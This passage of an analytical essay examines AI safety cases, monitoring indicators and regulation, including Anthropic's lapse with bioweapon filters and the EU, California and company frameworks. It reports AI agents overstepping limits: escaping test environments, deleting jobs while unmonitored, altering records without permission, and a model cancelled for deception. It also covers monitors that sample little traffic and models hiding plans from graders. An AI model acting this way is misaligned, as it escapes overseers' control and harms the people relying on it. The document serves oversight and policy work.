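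A completed template is therefore weak evidence that a developer decided carefully. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, colleagues changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The hypothetical developer could guard against this by giving the outside team a copy of the board's record on the day of the decision, since a date typed into the document by the developer would prove very little.

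### Does the board understand what it signs?

A board can sign a true and complete record without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but AI can now produce a coherent document that no person understands. Pressure to release quickly also leaves less time for scrutiny.

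Under one proposal, each decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that the person understands enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing it that way. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

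An examiner might ask the chair of the hypothetical developer's board what the agent could do if a hospital left an administrator's password in a settings file. A chair who understood the outside team's finding would answer that the agent could still alter records, because the databases reject only its delete commands. A chair who had read only the summary might say the problem was fixed.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions. Staff could also coach a director to pass, and a director who understands the risk may still accept it for the money.

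No one person can understand every part of a large safety case. The proposal allows decision-makers to rely on others where they have good reason to, so a test should also check whether directors know which parts they are taking on trust, and from whom. The list of things a director doesn't understand may be the most useful result of the test. For example, if nobody on the board can say how the agent would behave with a new tool, the board has a reason to approve the agent only without that tool.

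### When a safety case expires

An AI developer's claim that risks are negligible should have an end date, but its assumptions may fail long before then. The safety case should therefore name each important assumption, along with a measurement that tracks it and a result that would void the claim.

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) stated the conditions under which the report would cover a later model, and found that Opus 4.1 met them. Anthropic left out most evidence from Opus 4's use after release so that the argument could apply to a successor that nobody had used yet.

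Other conditions need regular measurement. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a carmaker claims that its cars detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If its data show 99%, the claim is false, even if no car has hit anyone. These indicators test whether the carmaker's reasons for believing its cars are safe still hold, unlike ordinary performance measures such as miles between breakdowns, which track how well the cars run.

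The hypothetical developer could use indicators like these:

| Assumption | Indicator | Result that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital databases reject the agent's delete commands | Deletions by the agent in the databases' own logs | One deletion |
| The agent can't reach any stored passwords | Passwords found in weekly searches | One password, at the hospital concerned |
| The monitor catches dangerous actions | Share of planted test actions that it flags | Below 99% in any week |
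| The agent alters at most two records a year without permission | Alterations that hospitals report | Three in one month |
| The agent is the version that the developer tested | Version number | Any change |

The row on altered records shows how an indicator can work when the harm itself is too rare to count. Suppose the developer got its figure of 1 in 10,000 per year by assuming two unauthorised alterations a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a severe incident. If hospitals report three alterations in the first month, either the assumption is wrong or this is a chance result expected in only about 1 in 1,500 months. The board would learn, before any patient died, that at three alterations a month, or 36 a year, the annual risk would be about 1 in 560, close to the outside team's estimate.

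An indicator is useful only if it can detect the problem. Zvi reports that Anthropic's monitoring examines only 0.2% of one kind of internal tool-use traffic. At that rate, about 1,500 dangerous actions would have to occur before the monitor had a 95% chance of examining at least one. An indicator can also stop working as models improve. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A safety case should treat an indicator as failed once it can no longer register change.

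Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose software that links a safety case to indicators like those in UL 4600. When a result crosses its threshold or the developer changes the model, the software identifies the affected claims for people to revise. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a template for cyber risks, not on a safety case in use. If a hospital found a stored password, such a system could reopen the hypothetical developer's claim about altered records immediately rather than at the next annual review.

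This suits products that change every few weeks, but the software can track only the assumptions that somebody entered. It also makes revision easy, so a safety case could change every day without the board reading it. The developer would still need to save a copy at each decision, or nobody could later tell which version the board had approved.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's disclosure of August 2026 shows how an assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Its most capable models at the time of the fault had classifiers, automatic filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million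 exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and Clubic reports that many vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so staff saw no alerts and had no list of missed alerts to review.

After finding the fault, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with a possible harmful use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the fault increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were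 short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take sustained contact. Zvi doubts that such help would take sustained contact, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one answer.

The search is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 would have caught real misuse. Red-teaming produced 378 of the flagged transcripts, and dividing that by the number of dangerous conversations red-teamers held in that period would give an estimate of Sonnet 5's catch rate. If they held about 400, it caught nearly all of them, but if they held 4,000, it missed about nine out of ten. Even a high catch rate would leave some doubt, because a real attacker would probably try harder to sound innocent.

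In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it changed this to "low but not negligible" and restated the February risk as low. Restating the February rating was right, because the danger at that time did not depend on whether anyone knew about the fault. Press accounts describe the rating as moving from "very low" to "low", which leaves out "but not negligible".

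The change of rating is harder to interpret. Zvi doubts that Anthropic has a strict definition separating "very low" from "low". If he is right, no measurement could have triggered the change automatically. Clear thresholds help only if the developer keeps them fixed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be justified, but a developer that changes a threshold should also publish the result under the old one.

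### What the February claim assumed

In February, Anthropic described its report as an assessment of its activities as a whole. The protections it listed included the real-time filters and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The low rating therefore depended on the filters running on all traffic except the approved exemptions, and on sound vetting of exempt users. On the contractor platforms, the filters did not run, and the only vetting was done by the outside vendors, much of it poorly. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the report's description of the system was also incomplete.

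An obvious daily check is to send a harmless test request through every route to the model, using a request the filters should block, and confirm that they block it and that an alert appears in the log. This would have exposed the fault on the first day, but only if the list of routes included the contractor platforms. Since Anthropic had overlooked those platforms as a source of risk, they might well have been missing from the list too.

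Anthropic could have run a better check without the list by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its filters examined, and matching any difference to the approved exemptions. The contractor platforms produced about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the gap would have been large. The total number of exchanges should come from a system that the filter setting can't affect, such as the records of computing use. For the same reason, Brandes wants to compare a decision record with a log that the decision-maker did not write.

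The lack of alerts was also a clue. Sonnet 5's flags averaged about 25 a week over the eleven months. The original filters would have produced a different number, but they should have produced some alerts on a platform where red-teamers deliberately asked for dangerous help. Treating a week with no alerts as a fault would probably have revealed the problem within days. Anthropic could also have made blocking and logging independent, so that one setting could not both disable a safeguard and hide the evidence that it was off.

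Anthropic said that the discovery made it more likely that similar faults exist elsewhere, and it found at least one more. According to Zvi, filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive behaviour out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models, and staff noticed only when they investigated a recent model's behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident, in which an internal agent deleted a large number of jobs and staff then discovered that it and other agents were running without monitoring.

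Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls would address the cause of incidents like the deleted jobs, but they can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic should therefore test them regularly by trying to start an agent without its protections and checking that the attempt fails.

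## What laws and company rules require of developers

As of December 2026, no statute in the European Union or the United States requires a regulator to accept a developer's safety case before the developer releases an AI model. Oil companies in the North Sea have worked under such a requirement since 1995. AI developers must write several other documents, some of which contain parts of a safety case. These documents differ mainly in how strong a claim the developer has to support and in what happens if the support is poor.

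### "Sufficiently substantiated arguments"

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act contains the closest thing in law to a claim of negligible risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. Its provider, the company that puts the model on the market, has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that this model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk.

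The Commission must reject the provider's arguments if it finds them insufficient, so the provider carries the burden of proof, as does a developer presenting a safety case. The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons for a rejection, and the provider can challenge those reasons in the court that heard Pfizer's case about virginiamycin.

The phrase "specific characteristics" limits which arguments will work. An inability argument fits it well. For example, a developer might have used most of its computing power to train a model on video, leaving the model poor at chemistry and programming. A control argument fits badly because monitoring is part of the service around the model, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without it. An argument from marginal risk fits worst because it concerns competitors' products.

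A provider whose argument is rejected can still sell its model, but must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developers of the most capable models would have to do much of this anyway under their own policies, so they have little reason to make an argument they would probably lose. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons".

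Article 6 allows a similar argument for AI systems with particular uses. The Act treats systems as high-risk if they are for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A provider can claim an exception if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The hypothetical developer might qualify if its agent copied notes about emergency patients into a standard form, but not if the agent ranked the patients by urgency.

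A provider that relies on this exception must document its assessment before selling the system, and give the document to national authorities if they ask. Nobody has to approve the assessment first, so a bad argument could go unnoticed until a patient is hurt. A 2026 amendment also postponed the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027.

### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way.

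METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the Code's chapter on safety and security. The process in it has four steps:

1. The developer identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it defines tiers according to what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current models have not reached.
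3. It tests which tier the model is in and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if the answer is yes.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks but describes its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, as "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but any judgment of the total risk is partly a guess until OpenAI can estimate the risk from manipulation.

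Developers define the tiers themselves, and some definitions are much easier to check than others. An outsider could test METR's example for cyber offence, in which a model reaches the tier if half the time it can solve hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's second tier for the same risk covers a model that gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Competent testers could disagree about what either phrase means.

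OpenAI's framework handles the burden of proof better. The company treats results from a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule this out.

A signatory to the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them arises.

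This document is closer to a safety case than any other linked to a law. Its list of conditions is especially useful. If Anthropic had listed the condition "our filters examine all traffic except approved exemptions", the fault on its contractor platforms would have voided the justification, although somebody would still have had to notice it.

The developer also has to repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months. METR's template includes exceptions for a model that has not changed, one that a more capable model will replace within a month, and one that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The last exception needs scrutiny because, as Zhao and colleagues showed for self-driving cars, an old version's record can support a new version's safety only if there are very good reasons to think the new version is no worse.

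The Code requires risks to be acceptable, which is a weaker standard than negligible, so a developer could meet it while admitting that a risk is substantial. Most readers will also never see why the developer judged the risks acceptable, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### What California punishes

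California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks and uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside assessors were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

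The developer does not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable. It could publish a summary describing a serious risk and release the model the same day if its own framework allowed this.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why SB 53 is so permissive. AI changes so fast that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to check what they disclose. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. This is a reasonable start, but its success depends on how much evidence developers include in their summaries.

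SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models. The law excuses a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

This rule gives a developer a practical reason to write a safety case before calling a risk negligible. If the claim turns out to be false, it is excused only if it was reasonable as well as made in good faith. A dated safety case would be the best evidence that it was reasonable, but it could also be evidence against the developer. If the hypothetical developer had called the risk negligible while its safety case left unanswered an outside team's finding of unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs, its lawyers would have trouble arguing that the claim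 was reasonable.

But the definition of catastrophic risk leaves a large gap. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

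An altered allergy record that kills one patient falls far short of a catastrophic risk. An incident in which the hypothetical agent corrupted records at 40 hospitals and 60 patients died might count if the agent had used a stolen password, but probably would not if it had misread a clerk's request. The developer could therefore tell hospitals that the risk to their patients is negligible without making a statement about catastrophic risk. General laws against deceptive advertising might still apply.

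New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban. Singer and colleagues count Illinois's frontier AI rules (SB 315) among those that SB 53 inspired.

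### Who could block a model?

By the start of December, Congress had considered stronger rules but had not passed any. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require large developers to write a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

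The safety provisions moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill includes review by independent verification organisations and would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Representative Sam Liccardo said that big developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside auditing, so these parts may have the best chance of passing. Under the June draft, though, the auditors would check whether a developer had followed its plan, so a developer with a poor plan could pass every audit.

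*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft that Senate negotiators have discussed. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe. Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

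Much would depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is unsafe, it is in OSHA's position in the Benzene case, and most of the evidence it needs is in the developer's files. A developer that had run few tests and written little down would then be harder to stop than a candid one. If the developer must show that the model is safe, the government can refuse permission for lack of evidence, as the British regulators do. Congress could also require the developer to file a safety case and let an agency block the release if the reasons in it do not support the claim. A court would then review the agency's reasons, probably under the standard in State Farm.

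A developer can't write a safety case for a claim that nobody has specified, and the Trump administration has held back models without setting a standard for their release. In June, Hyperdimensional's blog post *What Should Be Done* reported that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the administration's request. The blogger complained that nobody knew what a developer had to show to get permission, including the officials who gave it, and predicted that they would refuse every request until somebody wrote a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September.

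Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory risk frameworks, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

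Company rules are partly voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Anthropic once promised something very close to a safety case. Its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), called for "an affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

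Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, relies instead on regular risk reports that cover Anthropic's activities as a whole rather than one model at a time. Publishing them has let METR find weak reasoning that outsiders could not otherwise have seen. But Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause development when safeguards fall short, and may now continue if it has no significant lead over its rivals. It must estimate the risk and explain the estimate, but a high estimate does not automatically stop development.

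Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company may make it generally available only after a governance body has judged the safety case adequate. Anthropic's risk reports, by contrast, are not a condition of release. However, the governance bodies that approve DeepMind's response plans, such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, are all part of Google.

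DeepMind's framework requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level. A model below every level needs only an assessment that it is below them, and for most models that assessment is the whole argument for safety. A developer should therefore argue most carefully when it claims that it doesn't need a safety case, but Google's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro had gaps at this step.

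### OpenAI's "north star"

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to such harm. In September 2026, after its agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations, OpenAI also published guidelines for training.

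OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

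Several of OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training address problems that have ruined safety cases elsewhere. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, giving them a personal reason to care whether it is right. If nobody responded to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

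The Indian Express adds that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block a run. The programs that grade a model during training should not see its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. The guidelines also call for written dissents as "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why.

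thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full version a good list that would be "miles ahead of where we are today". He doubts that following all of it would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and worries about its reliance on listing risks one by one, since the list may be incomplete. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The last point is important for evidence. In the outside team's retest of the hypothetical agent, the database rejected all four attempts to delete records, and a log of successful deletions would have shown nothing.

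The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a process for all three stages. The company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases", and a model must pass a safety review before moving from training to internal use and then to the public. During training, frontier models have no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape their isolation.

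OpenAI had called safety cases an aspiration seven weeks earlier. A company can introduce a new review process in that time, but it cannot solve the scientific problem that OpenAI said prevented rigorous safety cases. The documents OpenAI now calls safety cases are probably useful early versions, but the name does not mean that they meet the nuclear industry's standard.

Outsiders will see some of them. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will see safety case documentation, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive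 to subvert their overseers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. These two claims are good ones for an outsider to assess because evidence could prove them wrong.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access.

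### Setting a common standard

A shared standard would help honest developers as well as their critics. HSE lets operators of hazardous sites rely on established codes of good practice, but AI has few such codes. In a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI argued that standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". It has also backed California bills on independent safety assessments (SB 813) and standards for AI auditors (AB 1405).

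Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These companies know more than anyone about how to test frontier models, but they would be setting the standard for their own products. A body that also included hospitals, insurers and independent researchers would be less likely to adopt its founders' existing practices as the standard.

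In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to nuclear licensing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a set capability limit. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what the models do.

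OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would base them on other tests and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. If perplexity determined when a safety case was required, developers would largely control whether they had to produce one.

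### More paperwork?

Many people will suspect that duties like these produce documents rather than safety. David Robinson is a strong witness for that view because he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its models. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that, after leaving, he described the company's culture as "broken". He thinks OpenAI moves from launch to launch without the care the work needs. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws".

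METR's warning about its own template also supports the objection. METR based the template on the Code and SB 53 but does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels", so a developer could fill in every section and still have a dangerous model.

SB 53 may even encourage vague documents, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and can reduce that risk by promising little. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline legal requirements, and uses a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*, for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. There may be good reasons for this separation, such as legal definitions that don't fit OpenAI's research, but it may also make stronger promises in the *Preparedness Framework* harder to enforce.

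The best reply to Robinson is that documents change behaviour when somebody can use them against their author. The Nimrod's safety case was useless partly because nobody with the power to ground the aircraft read it as a warning. An Attorney General can compare a developer's public claim with its files, an employee can point to a broken commitment, and a reviewer like METR can show that a conclusion doesn't follow. None of them could do much if the developer had written nothing. The nuclear plants and busy airports that Robinson offers as models for AI companies also depend on a great deal of paperwork. He objects to reports written without enough care, which is a reason to give the reports consequences.

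OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. This shows that internal tests can change a decision, but it is only modest evidence that written duties are useful. Altman said the model would not have been good for users, and OpenAI might have cancelled it for that reason alone.

The objection is stronger against rules that only require a developer to describe what it does than against rules that let someone else reject its reasons. Article 52 requires a public authority to accept or reject the developer's argument. Under most of the other rules, a developer can write a poor justification and carry on unless a regulator or an employee later objects.

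The table compares the main rules that apply now or that the companies have adopted, as well as Article 6, which will apply from December 2027. "No" means that the rule does not explicitly require something, although a good developer might do it anyway.

| Rule | Defined claim | Hazard analysis | Stated reasoning | Contrary evidence | Outside review | Expiry condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
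| AI Act, Article 52 | Yes: no systemic risk | No | Yes | No | Yes, by the Commission | No |
| AI Act, Article 6 | Yes: no significant risk of harm | Partly | Yes | No | Only if authorities ask | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: "acceptable", by the developer's own criteria | Yes | Yes | Partly: uncertainties and evaluators' reports | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | No | Partly | Summaries only | No | Developer must disclose its extent | No |
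| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Partly: an overall level of risk | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: a goal for most reports | Partly: regular new reports |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Partly: acceptable risk at critical levels | Yes | Yes, at critical levels | No | No | Partly: updates after release |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Partly: "acceptable" | Yes | Yes | No | Where available and appropriate | Yes |
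| OpenAI's training guidelines | No | Partly | Yes | Yes: written dissents | No: vetoes by senior managers | Partly: automatic pauses |
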